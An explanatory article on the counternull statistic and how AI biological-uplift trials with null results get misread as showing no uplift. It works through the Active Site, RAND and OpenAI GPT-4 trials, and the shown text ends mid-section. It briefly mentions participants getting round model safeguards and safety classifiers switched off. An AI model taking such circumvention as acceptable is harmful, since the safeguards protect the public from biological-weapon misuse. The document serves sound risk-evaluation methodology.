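# Reporting the counternull when an AI uplift trial finds no significant effect

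## How "no significant uplift" comes to be read as "no uplift"

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model improves people's performance at a task beyond what other available tools allow. This gain is called uplift. The organisers give the model to one group of participants (the model arm) and compare them with a second group that has only ordinary tools such as search engines (the control arm). The tasks usually stand in for something dangerous, most often work that could lead to a biological weapon, so the size of the gain affects how tightly a company or government ought to guard the model. Several of the best-known trials have found no statistically significant difference between the arms, and readers have tended to conclude that the model adds no risk, which does not follow from that result. One proposed remedy is to report an additional number, the counternull, alongside the usual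 ones.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran what was then the largest trial of its type. It recruited 153 novices from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to a control arm and 77 to a model arm. The control arm could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The model arm could use the internet and the mid-2025 models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five laboratory tasks that together model a workflow with both peaceful and dangerous uses. The staff who judged success did not know which arm a sample came from.

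In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the result in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The primary outcome, which they had fixed before the trial began, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the model arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%) did so (p = 0.759).

The p-value of 0.759 is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null value were true. The null value is the effect size that means the model makes no difference, which is 0 for a difference between two success rates and 1 for a ratio of them. If the null value is true, the nine people who succeeded would have succeeded in either arm, and since the arms are almost the same size, each had a roughly even chance of being assigned to the model arm. The probability that four or more of the nine would be assigned there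 is about 75%, as it is for getting four or more heads in nine fair coin tosses. Allowing for the exact sizes of the arms brings the figure to 75.9%.

Hong and colleagues were testing whether the model helps, so they counted a result as "extreme" only if it favoured the model at least as much as the observed result did. This makes their p-value one-sided. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, so it can also detect a model that makes people perform worse. This matters when comparing trials, because a two-sided p-value close to 1 means the two arms did almost equally well, whereas a one-sided p-value close to 1 means the model arm did much worse than the control arm.

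The estimate is the effect size observed in a trial. Here the risk difference (the model arm's rate minus the control arm's) is −1.4 percentage points, and the risk ratio (the model arm's rate divided by the control arm's) is 0.79.

### What the p-value leaves open

By convention, researchers reject the null value when the p-value falls below 0.05. Hong and colleagues got a p-value of 0.759, so they could not reject it, and theirs is a null result. That p-value was calculated by assuming that the model does nothing, so it is a mistake, though an easy one, to read it as a 76% chance that the model does nothing.

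Effect sizes other than zero also fit the data. Suppose the model raises a novice's chance of success by half, from 6.6% to 9.9%. A model arm of 77 people would still produce four or fewer successes about one time in nine. If the model doubled the chance, a result that low would occur about one time in fifty, so the data count against a doubling. But these calculations treat the control arm's 6.6% as exact, although it comes from only five successes. A confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at a stated level, allows for chance variation in both arms. The trial's 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

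With five successes in the control arm, the model arm would have needed 13 for the same test to give a significant result. Twelve would have given a p-value of 0.064. So people with the model could have succeeded at more than twice the rate of people without it (15.6% against 6.6%), and the paper would still have had to report no significant difference.

The reason is low power. Power is the probability that a trial gives a significant result if the true effect has a stated size, and researchers calculate it in advance to decide how many people to recruit. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without the model and 40.4% with it. They needed about 75 people per arm to detect that difference with 90% power, and they recruited that many. But the tasks proved much harder than the pilot work had suggested, and there were only nine successes in all. They recalculated the power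 afterwards using the control arm's actual success rate, 6.6%. The power was 73% if the model triples the odds of success, but only 36% if it doubles them, which would raise the rate to about 12%. A trial like this one would therefore miss a doubling of the odds nearly two times out of three, and Hong and colleagues call it underpowered.

In cell culture, one of the five tasks, 68.8% of the model arm succeeded against 55.3% of the control arm (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The two estimates of the effect are similar, but a reader who goes by significance alone would conclude from the first analysis that the models did not help and from the second that they did.

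### From the paper to the headline

Hong and colleagues first state the result accurately in their abstract. They "observed no significant difference in the primary endpoint", where "significant" refers to a statistical test. By the end of the abstract, they write that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures", which is a claim about the size of the models' effect. In the discussion they go further and write that access "did not improve completion" of the primary outcome, though they add in the same sentence that low success rates in both arms "limit informativeness". People who retell a result tend to leave out qualifications like this one.

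Active Site's plain-language account is more careful on this point than the paper. It warns that the intervals are wide and that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". The arithmetic bears this out: two more successes in the model arm would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. The conclusion there is "some confidence" that the models had no large effect, which is a long way from no effect. A commentary from the University of Virginia, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), also keeps the uncertainty in view and describes the gain across the separate steps as "statistically uncertain but directionally consistent". Its one-line summary is less guarded. There the effect in physical laboratories "remains modest and task-dependent", as if the trial had established a small gain. (It had not established that either.)

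By November 2026, researchers and commentators were trying to explain an absence of uplift that the trial had not shown. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and at the research institute RAND had gone through the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) first report, accurately, that success rates "did not differ significantly between the two groups". A paragraph later they look for reasons "why the LLMs failed to uplift novice participants", and they presuppose the same failure in their title. They also describe a dispute over the trial. Some commentators thought it confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only with practice, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet.

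Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, including consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. The bad advice helps to explain why so few people in the model arm finished. But the analysis cannot show whether the same people would have done any worse without a model, because the only evidence on that comes from the control arm, which had no conversations to read.

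### RAND's red-team study and its retellings

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by RAND in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 12 teams of three researchers play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

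The cells with a model averaged 3.30 and the cells without one averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, this time two-sided. People often describe the study as having 15 cells, but the p-value covers only 12. Mouton and colleagues kept the other three, which had different mixes of skills, separate.

The report gives every cell's score, so readers can calculate how much its 12 plans could reveal. The scores range from 1.98 to 5.11, and with that much scatter the cells with a model would have had to beat the others by about a full point to reach significance. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study could not distinguish a gain of 0.8 from no effect, though such a gain would have lifted the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, above the part of the scale labelled "untenable" and into the part labelled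 "problematic".

The three extra cells suggest where the scatter came from. Two of them, whose members had little experience of either biology or language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. That score is somewhat inflated, because fewer experts gave it and the cell skipped the formal adjudication, which had lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. Still, Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a model. They also found that one of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, so the comparison measured the safeguards along with the model's knowledge.

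They acknowledged that weak role-playing or the limits of the design could by themselves produce "a null result regardless of the existence of an LLM threat capability", and that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. Yet the report's first key finding is that attack planning "currently lies beyond their capability frontier". That finding has some support apart from the p-value, since the experts judged none of the plans good enough to carry out. But because the plans were bad in both groups, this is evidence that planning is hard rather than evidence about what the model added.

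Outside the report, the wording quickly became stronger. RAND's press release was titled "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack", which the news site DailyAI (2024) mistook for the title of the report. RAND's newsletter, in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), dropped "meaningfully" and said the results suggest that "today's LLMs do not increase the operational risk of a biological attack". The next day, a forum contributor posting as Lizka (2024) shared the study under the title *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, which turns a difference too small to detect into a finding of no difference. DailyAI went furthest. Its article correctly quotes the report's sentence about "no statistically significant difference", but then paraphrases it as "ChatGPT isn't going to tell you anything you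 can't already Google." Each change is small, but together they produce a claim about every user of every current model, based on only 12 plans.

Walsh (2024) questioned RAND's conclusion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, judging that it "may be an overstatement". The main complaint was that RAND had tested the writing of plans but not carrying them out. Walsh also noted that significance depends largely on the number of data points, so the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. This is correct, but the difference RAND found was negative, so the same difference in a much larger study would have shown that the models made the plans worse. A larger study would also have given a narrower interval, and with it some idea of how large a benefit one could rule out.

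Walsh's other example is a trial that OpenAI reported in the same month as RAND. OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Critics objected to a correction in the company's analysis, which made significance harder to reach but did not change the participants' scores. Walsh notes that the result would have been significant without the correction.

At the end of 2025 RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a title that reads like a retraction of the earlier study. In it, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge and poor benchmarks may create "a false sense of security". Their evidence is a set of dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a test case. They had no control arm and no participants to compare, so they did not measure uplift as a trial would,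 and their paper does not show that the earlier study's numbers were wrong. They also used newer models and asked a different question. The two papers contradict each other only if the earlier one is read as finding that AI adds no risk.

### The case that the null result was informative

A null result can still be informative. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, argues this well for the Active Site trial, though Righetti is a senior author of the trial and not a neutral judge. In a post published by METR, Righetti calls the result "very informative" for two reasons. It surprised most of the specialists and practised forecasters who had made predictions about it, and several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. It also provided a baseline for what novices can do without a model, which had been a major point of disagreement. The forecasters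 had expected success rates of 12% without the models and 27% with them. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that once the respondents knew the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their forecasts of biological risk converged into a notably narrower range.

The trial's results partly support Righetti. The forecasters expected 27% of novices with a model to complete the core tasks, which was far too high. If that were the true rate, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur less than once in a million trials. They also overestimated the gain in percentage points, since they expected 15 and a 95% interval for the risk difference ends at about seven. But their forecast also implied that novices with a model would succeed 2.25 times as often as novices without one, and that ratio lies inside the trial's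 interval. So the trial gave good reason to believe that the tasks were harder than the specialists had thought, and that mid-2025 models would not enable a large share of novices to complete them. It did not settle whether the models doubled a small chance of success, which may well be the question that matters when the worry is about a few successes among a great many attempts.

Righetti also cautions that a small estimate may understate what practised users would gain. A trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well participants use it, and many people are slow to learn. In the model arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of an experiment and helped find what went wrong.

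Righetti can draw a lesson from the null result by comparing it with the 27% that forecasters had expected. Most readers of a null result have only zero to compare it with. The counternull is the effect size, other than the null value, that would give the same p-value if a researcher tested it instead. Printing it beside the p-value shows readers a second effect size that the data support exactly as well as zero, which should make it harder to mistake "no significant uplift" for "no uplift".

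## Calculating the counternull with the doubling shortcut

The counternull comes from psychology, where small experiments and overinterpreted p-values were familiar problems long before uplift trials. Rosenthal and Rubin (1994) introduced it in *The Counternull Value of an Effect Size* as the value supported by "exactly the same amount of evidence" as the null value, using the p-value to measure that evidence.

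Rosenthal, a psychologist, and Rubin, a statistician, had two errors in mind. One is taking a null result for a zero effect, as in the retellings of the Active Site and RAND trials. The other is taking a small p-value to mean that a finding is important, as readers often do, although a large enough trial will make almost any difference significant. Suppose 10,000 people took part in an online uplift trial, half of them with a model, and the model arm scored 0.1 points higher on a ten-point scale. If individual scores had a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of 1.8 points, the p-value would be about 0.005, but the counternull would be only 0.2 points. A reader who sees both numbers can tell that the effect is real but tiny.

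Rosenthal and Rubin wrote that reporting the counternull "virtually eliminates" both errors. That is a prediction about how people will interpret results, and calculating the counternull correctly does not guarantee it.

### Why doubling works

In many common situations the counternull is twice the estimate. If the same trial were run many times, the estimates would scatter by chance around the true effect. The shortcut assumes that this scatter is symmetric, so that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given amount as too low by that amount, and that it keeps the same shape whatever the true effect is. Under these assumptions, the p-value of any effect size depends only on how far that effect size is from the estimate.

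If a trial estimates a gain of 0.88 points, the counternull is double that, 1.76 points. To test zero, a researcher calculates how often an estimate would land at least 0.88 points from a true effect of zero. To test 1.76, the researcher does the same calculation for a true effect of 1.76. The two p-values are equal because the distance and the scatter are the same in both tests. No other effect size is 0.88 points from the estimate, so 1.76 is the only counternull.

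In symbols, let *d* be the estimate, θ₀ the null value and θ the value to find. The two must be equally far from the estimate:

|*d* − θ| = |*d* − θ₀|

This equation has two solutions. One is θ₀ itself, and the other is the doubling shortcut:

counternull = 2*d* − θ₀

For a difference between two arms, θ₀ is 0 and the counternull is 2*d*. For a ratio, θ₀ is 1. Ratios and counts of rare successes seldom have symmetric sampling distributions, so the shortcut can give a badly wrong counternull for either.

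The argument also requires a two-sided p-value. In a one-sided test for uplift, the p-value rises with the tested effect size, so no two effect sizes have the same p-value. If the p-value for zero is 0.045, the p-value for the counternull is 0.955. When the estimate favours the model, readers can double the one-sided p-value to get the two-sided one. They will often have to do this, since OpenAI and Active Site both used one-sided tests.

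Unlike the shortcut, Rosenthal and Rubin's definition also covers effects that take several numbers to describe, such as the differences among three or more arms, for which researchers cannot calculate an ordinary confidence interval.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

The GPT-4 trial that OpenAI published in January 2024 is convenient for practice because its main outcome is a difference between average scores. Its results don't show what current models can do, since GPT-4 is several generations old. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, notes in *Risky Business* that OpenAI later classified another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High capability in the biological domain".

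OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biology experts, all with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to a control arm with only the internet and half to a model arm with the internet and GPT-4, so each arm had 25 experts and 25 students. The experts in the model arm used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students in that arm used the standard version, and some spent a good deal of their time trying to get round its safeguards.

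Participants worked alone on five written research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which arm they came from. The main measure was accuracy, meaning whether an answer included all the key steps. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it.

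With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy was 0.88 points higher and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Doubling these gains gives counternulls of 1.76 and 0.50. The scorers also rated completeness, the amount of necessary detail. It rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, so the counternulls are 1.64 and 0.82. OpenAI found none of these gains statistically significant.

The shortcut is reasonable here even though scores on a scale like this can easily bunch up at one end. If two arms of equal size have scores skewed in the same way, the skew cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so the difference is distributed symmetrically. OpenAI also got the same results when it repeated its analysis with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses the ranks of the scores and does not require them to follow a bell curve.

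The shortcut suits another of OpenAI's analyses much less well. The company counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, treating that score as a sign of more worrying ability. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached it, compared with one of the 25 without. With so few successes, the sampling distribution of the difference is skewed, so doubling the observed 12 percentage points would give only a rough counternull.

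The estimates do not justify "at most" in OpenAI's summary, "at most a mild uplift". For experts, 0.88 points is the gain that fits the data best, not the largest gain that fits them. A gain of 1.76 points fits them exactly as well as no gain. Giving both numbers would have made the summary less reassuring. Readers still would not have known whether 1.76 points is a lot, and OpenAI said it did not know what size of effect would be meaningful.

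To report a counternull fully, a reader needs the p-value it shares with zero. OpenAI printed no p-value beside either accuracy gain. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, wrote in a critique of the study that a competent journal would not have allowed this omission. He also complained that OpenAI had not named its test, but the appendix identifies it as a one-sided t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages.

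A footnote gives a clue to the missing number. OpenAI concedes there that total accuracy would have shown a significant difference if tested alone, without the disputed correction, which set a threshold stricter than 0.05. The one-sided p-value must therefore have been below 0.05, and the two-sided one below 0.10. The footnote does not specify which difference, but the experts' gain is more likely because it is much larger. If OpenAI meant the two groups combined, the average gain was about 0.57 points and its counternull is 1.13.

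Marcus offers a different kind of rough p-value. On all five tasks, more experts reached the 8-point mark with GPT-4 than without it, and the chance of five coins all landing heads is 1 in 32, or about 0.03. But the same 50 people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 arm happened to get the abler experts, it would tend to lead on every task, so the true probability of it leading on all five by luck is higher than 1 in 32.

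### The interval from zero to the counternull

A counternull is closely related to a confidence interval, and this relation explains how far readers can rely on a counternull. *Indices of Effect Size*, the manual of a package for the statistical language R, explains that a 95% confidence interval contains all the effect sizes whose p-value is above 0.05. More generally, an interval at level 1 − α contains the effect sizes with p-values above α, so a 90% interval contains those with p-values above 0.10.

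Now let α be *p*, the two-sided p-value for an effect of zero. The confidence interval at level 1 − *p* contains the effect sizes whose p-values are higher than *p*. Under symmetry, these are the effect sizes closer to the estimate than zero is, because p-values rise as effect sizes get closer to the estimate. The interval therefore runs from zero to the counternull, which is equally far from the estimate on the other side.

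The confidence level of a null–counternull interval can be very low. RAND's red-team study had a two-sided p-value of 0.64 for a difference of −0.22 points. Its counternull is −0.44, and the range from −0.44 to 0 is only a 36% confidence interval. The study's 95% interval is more than four times as wide. A researcher who always calculated 36% intervals would miss the true effect in 64% of trials, so nobody would choose that level in advance. With a counternull, the data determine the level, which changes from trial to trial, so 36% is not the long-run success rate of null–counternull intervals in general.

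It follows that when an estimate is positive but not significant, the counternull always lies below the upper end of the 95% interval. The proof takes two lines. Let *s* be the standard error, which measures how far estimates scatter from one repetition of the trial to the next, and let *c* be the number of standard errors needed for significance in a two-sided test (about 2). If the result is not significant, then

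*d* < *c* × *s*

and adding *d* to both sides gives

2*d* < *d* + *c* × *s*

The left side is the counternull and the right side is the upper limit of the 95% interval.

In OpenAI's student group, the counternull is probably far below the upper confidence limit. OpenAI's text does not give the standard deviation of the scores, but a value of 1.8 points fits the footnote, because it would give the experts' gain a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. If the students' scores had the same standard deviation, their gain of 0.25 points had a two-sided p-value of about 0.63 and a 95% interval from −0.77 to 1.27. The counternull of 0.50 is less than half the upper limit, so it is not the largest uplift that the trial left open.

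For a significant estimate the order is reversed, and the counternull lies above the upper limit. In the imaginary trial of 10,000 people, the counternull was 0.2 points and the 95% interval would end at 0.17. The counternull is therefore a cautious check against mistaking significance for importance, because if 0.2 points is too small to matter, so is every effect in the interval. It is less cautious with null results, where the danger is that readers will underestimate what the model might do.

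The counternull for OpenAI's expert group could lie above or below the upper confidence limit. That trial used a stricter threshold for significance, whereas the proof applies to the ordinary two-sided threshold of 0.05. With a standard deviation of 1.8, the experts' two-sided p-value would be about 0.09, and the counternull of 1.76 would lie just below an upper limit of 1.90. If the scores varied a little less, the p-value would drop below 0.05 and the counternull would lie above the limit.

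### Why the sample size drops out

The formula 2*d* − θ₀ doesn't use the standard error or the number of participants. If experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher, the counternull is 1.76 whether the trial had 10 participants or 1,000. The table shows what changes with the number of participants in trials with two equal arms, the same gain of 0.88 points and an assumed standard deviation of 1.8.

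| Participants | Counternull | Two-sided p-value | 95% confidence interval | Confidence level of the interval from 0 to 1.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.76 | 0.46 | −1.75 to 3.51 | 54% |
| 50 | 1.76 | 0.09 | −0.14 to 1.90 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.76 | less than one in a trillion | 0.66 to 1.10 | over 99.9% |

With 10 participants, the data are compatible with a model that greatly lowers people's scores and with one that raises them by three and a half points. Zero and 1.76 are just two of the many values in that wide range. With 1,000 participants, a test would reject both zero and 1.76. The counternull still has exactly as much support as zero, but both have practically none.

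A counternull therefore can't be interpreted on its own. Readers can work out a trial's precision from the counternull and the two-sided p-value together, because half the counternull is the estimate and the p-value gives the number of standard errors between that estimate and zero. In the middle row, a p-value of 0.09 corresponds to about 1.73 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.88 divided by 1.73, or 0.51 points. Readers can then calculate the confidence interval. The method fails only when the estimate is exactly zero.

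Developers still report little more than whether a small trial's result was significant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "small-N" trial that compared novices using a pre-launch version of the model Beam with novices using Kimi K3, an existing model. The results were one input to the assessment of the extra risk from releasing Beam. The report lists "The study is not statistically significant" among the limitations. The null value in such a trial is no difference between the two models, so the counternull is twice the observed difference in scores if the scores are distributed symmetrically. Reporting it would take one more line, but in a trial that small, readers would need the p-value on the same line. Without it, they might give the doubled figure as much weight as one from a trial with hundreds of participants.

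### What "equally supported" means

The data support 1.76 exactly as well as zero in the sense that the two values have the same p-value. This does not mean that they are equally probable, much less that each has a 50% chance of being true. Every value between them has more support than either. With 50 participants and the assumed standard deviation, the observed data are about four and a half times as likely if the true gain is 0.88 points as they are if it is zero or 1.76.

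To get from a p-value to the probability that an effect size is true, a reader needs a prior, a judgement of how plausible each effect size was before the trial. Bayes' rule says that the odds between any two effect sizes after the trial are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of how well the two predict the data. When the scatter is symmetric, zero and the counternull predict the data equally well, so that ratio is 1 and the trial does not change the odds between them.

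Two readers can accept that the experts' result supports zero and 1.76 equally and still disagree about which is likelier, because they held different priors. Suppose one reader expected roughly no uplift, with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of one point. This reader considered zero 4.7 times as plausible as 1.76 before the trial, and should still do so afterwards. Suppose the other expected GPT-4 to help considerably, with a prior of the same width centred on 1.5 points. This reader considered 1.76 three times as plausible as zero before the trial, and should also keep that ratio afterwards.

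The trial should still change both readers' estimates of the effect. The first reader's best guess moves from zero to 0.70 points and the second's from 1.5 to 1.01, so their disagreement shrinks from 1.5 points to about 0.3. Neither ends up at zero or at the counternull.

A sceptic could fairly object that the counternull gives a large effect more prominence than it deserves if there was good reason beforehand to expect a small one. That reason has to come from outside the trial, such as from earlier trials or tests of what the model knows, and the sceptic can state it for others to dispute. A reader who takes "not significant" to mean "zero" has also favoured one value, choosing zero over the counternull without giving a reason, though the trial supports both equally. In safety work, that habit makes it easier to overlook a danger. OpenAI pointed out in discussing its own trial that the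 usual statistical methods are built to avoid false alarms, while in assessing the risk from a model, missing a danger may be far worse.

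## Calculating it for small samples and skewed outcomes

The doubling shortcut works only when estimates scatter symmetrically around the true effect. Success rates often don't, because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Estimates from very small trials often don't either, because only a few results are possible. In these cases a researcher can double the estimate on a different scale, or test one effect size after another until one gives the same p-value as zero effect.

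### Doubling on another scale

To change the scale, a researcher converts the estimate into a quantity whose scatter is roughly symmetric, doubles that, and converts the result back.

Correlations are a simple case. Psychologists often express the difference between two arms as a correlation *r* between being in the model arm and scoring well. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so plain doubling fails for large values: 0.6 would become 1.2. The quantity *r*/√(1 − *r*²) has no such limit. When the arms are the same size, it equals half the difference between the average scores, measured in standard deviations. Doubling it and converting back gives, for a positive correlation,

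counternull *r* = √(4*r*² / (1 + 3*r*²))

For a correlation of 0.6, the counternull is 0.83. The formula agrees with the simpler method of doubling the effect where both apply. If the scores in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the experts' gain of 0.88 points corresponds to a correlation of 0.24. The formula gives a counternull of 0.44, which is the correlation for a gain of 1.76 points, twice the observed gain.

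Success rates are commonly compared on three scales. A risk difference can be doubled directly, without conversion. A risk ratio is first put on a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving the success rate are equally far from no change. Doubling the logarithm squares the ratio, so the counternull is the square of the risk ratio. The counternull of an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success in the two arms (successes divided by failures) instead of the rates, is also its square.

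The cell-culture task in the Active Site trial of 153 novices shows how much the choice matters. Hong and colleagues reported that 53 of 77 people in the model arm succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 in the control arm. The last column of the table converts each counternull into a success rate for the model arm, assuming the control arm's true rate is the observed 55.3%.

| Scale | Estimate | Counternull | Model-arm success rate |
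|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 13.6 points | 27.1 points | 82% |
| Risk ratio (logarithmic) | 1.25 | 1.55 | 86% |
| Odds ratio (logarithmic) | 1.79 | 3.20 | 80% |

The three answers differ because each assumes symmetric scatter on a different scale, and the scatter can't be exactly symmetric on all three. The risk ratio is the least suitable here. With a control rate of 55.3%, it can't exceed 1.81, the value at which everyone in the model arm succeeds. It also gives a different answer if the researcher counts failures instead of successes. The failure rate was 31.2% with the models and 44.7% without, a ratio of 0.70. Squaring that ratio implies that 78% of the model arm would succeed, whereas squaring the ratio of success rates implies 86%. The odds ratio has no ceiling and gives 80% either way, so it is usually the best choice when successes are common.

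A published confidence interval can help readers judge whether a scale is suitable. The interval for the trial's primary outcome, 0.24 to 2.62 around a risk ratio of 0.79, is symmetric on the logarithmic scale but not on the original scale, because the upper limit is 3.3 times the estimate and the estimate is 3.3 times the lower limit.

With rare successes, the scales can disagree by far more than a few points. Take an invented trial with 100 people in each arm, in which five succeed with the model and one succeeds without it. Doubling the risk difference of 4 points implies a success rate of 9% in the model arm. Squaring the risk ratio of 5 implies 25%, and squaring the odds ratio of 5.2 implies 22%. A developer who could choose the scale after seeing the data could report a counternull of 9% or of 25% from the same six successes. Researchers should therefore name the scale in the analysis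 plan, before the trial starts. (Logarithms also fail completely if one arm has no successes.)

### Searching for the matching p-value

A search avoids the need for a symmetric scale. The researcher picks an effect size, calculates the p-value for the null hypothesis that it is the true effect, and repeats this for many other effect sizes. Plotted against effect size, the p-values rise to a peak near the estimate and then fall. This curve is called the p-value function, and *Edgington's Method for Random-Effects Meta-Analysis Part I* (2025) describes it as providing evidence "against all possible null hypotheses."

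*Towards replicability with confidence intervals for the exceedance probability* (2018) explains that a horizontal line on such a plot crosses the curve at the two ends of a confidence interval. If the researcher draws the line at the p-value of the null value, it crosses the curve at the null value and the counternull.

For success rates, the p-values can come from Fisher's exact test. This test treats the total number of successes as fixed and calculates the probability of each way they could be split between the arms. It usually uses an odds ratio of 1, meaning no uplift, but it works for any odds ratio.

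The cell-culture task had 95 successes, 53 of them in the model arm. If the odds ratio were 1, the probability that 53 or more of the 95 would fall in that arm would be 0.059, which is the one-sided p-value that Hong and colleagues reported. If the odds ratio were about 3.2, 53 would be fewer than expected, and the probability of 53 or fewer would also be 0.059, so 3.2 is the counternull. Squaring the observed odds ratio gave the same figure. This result, which just missed significance in a one-sided test, therefore supports a rise in the success rate from 55% to about 80% as well as it supports no rise.

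In the invented trial with six successes, the search gives a counternull odds ratio of about 56, twice the 27 that squaring gives. With an odds ratio of 1, the probability that at least five of the six successes would be in the model arm is 0.106. The search finds the odds ratio at which the probability of five or fewer falls to 0.106. If the control rate were 1%, an odds ratio of 56 would mean a success rate of 36% in the model arm. The two methods disagree because, with only one success in the control arm, the distribution of the estimate is far from symmetric even on the logarithmic scale.

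### Two definitions of a two-sided p-value

These searches doubled the smaller tail. One tail is the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one, and the other is the probability of a result at least as low. *Bridging Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial (BFF) inferences using confidence distribution* (2020) uses this definition. The other common definition, used by R's built-in Fisher test, adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more probable than the observed one.

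The definitions agree when the distribution is symmetric but can differ greatly when it is skewed. In a trial with equal arms, the distribution can be symmetric under the null value and very skewed under the counternull. In the invented trial, both definitions give a p-value of 0.21 for no uplift. But if the true odds ratio is large, the most probable result is that all six successes fall in the model arm. The second definition leaves that result out because it is too probable, and counts only the results with five or fewer successes in that arm. Their combined probability falls to 0.21 at an odds ratio of 26. The doubling definition requires it to fall to half of that, which takes an odds ratio of 56. Two researchers could therefore analyse the same data correctly and report counternulls of 26 and 56.

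The doubling definition works better for a counternull because each tail's probability changes smoothly with the tested odds ratio, so the search normally ends at a single value. Under the other definition, the p-value jumps whenever a result becomes probable enough to leave the sum, and it may skip the value the researcher is looking for. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* describes a related problem found by the statistician Dupont, in which very small changes to the counts could change the p-value substantially. Dupont proposed doubling the one-sided p-value to prevent this. Even in the larger cell-culture comparison, the p-value is 0.12 with doubling and about 0.10 without. A report should state which definition it used so that readers can reproduce the counternull.

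### Skewed scores

Scores can also be skewed, for instance when one participant does far better than everyone else. Rank tests such as the Mann-Whitney test, which OpenAI used as a check on its results, reduce the influence of such participants. To find a counternull with this test, the researcher assumes that the model raises everyone's score by the same amount, called a location shift. The researcher subtracts a possible shift from every score in the model arm, repeats the test, and tries other shifts until a nonzero shift gives the same p-value as the original test.

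In an invented trial with five people in each arm, the control arm scores 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10, and the model arm scores 3, 6, 9, 12 and 40. The averages differ by 8.4 points, so doubling the difference would give a counternull of 16.8, but the person who scored 40 accounts for most of the difference.

The Mann-Whitney test compares each person in the model arm with each person in the control arm, which makes 25 pairs. The person with the model scores higher in 18 pairs and lower in seven, and the two-sided p-value is 0.31. Subtracting a counternull shift from the model arm's scores reverses this balance, so the person with the model scores higher in only seven pairs and the p-value is the same. Seven of the 25 differences are larger than any shift between 7 and 8 points, so every shift in that range, such as 7.5, is a counternull. The matching estimate is the median of the 25 differences, 4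 points.

If the model is more likely to multiply scores than to add to them, the researcher can use the ratio within each pair instead. The p-value for no uplift stays the same because the order of the scores doesn't change. The counternull becomes any factor between 3 and 4.

### Counternull sets

The rank test gave a range of counternulls because its p-value changes in steps. *Counternull Sets in Randomized Experiments* (Bind and Rubin, 2025) includes such ranges in its definition of the counternull. The paper applies the counternull to randomization tests, whose p-values depend only on how the trial assigned people to the arms.

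A randomization test starts from a sharp null hypothesis, which specifies the model's effect on every participant. Usually this is that the model changes nobody's result. If so, each person would have had the same result in the other arm, so the researcher can calculate the difference between the arms under every possible assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the one observed.

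The researcher can test other sharp hypotheses in the same way. To test whether the model adds two points to everyone's score, the researcher subtracts two points from each score in the model arm. If the hypothesis is true, this gives the scores those people would have had without the model, so everyone's score in either arm is known. The researcher then goes through the assignments again.

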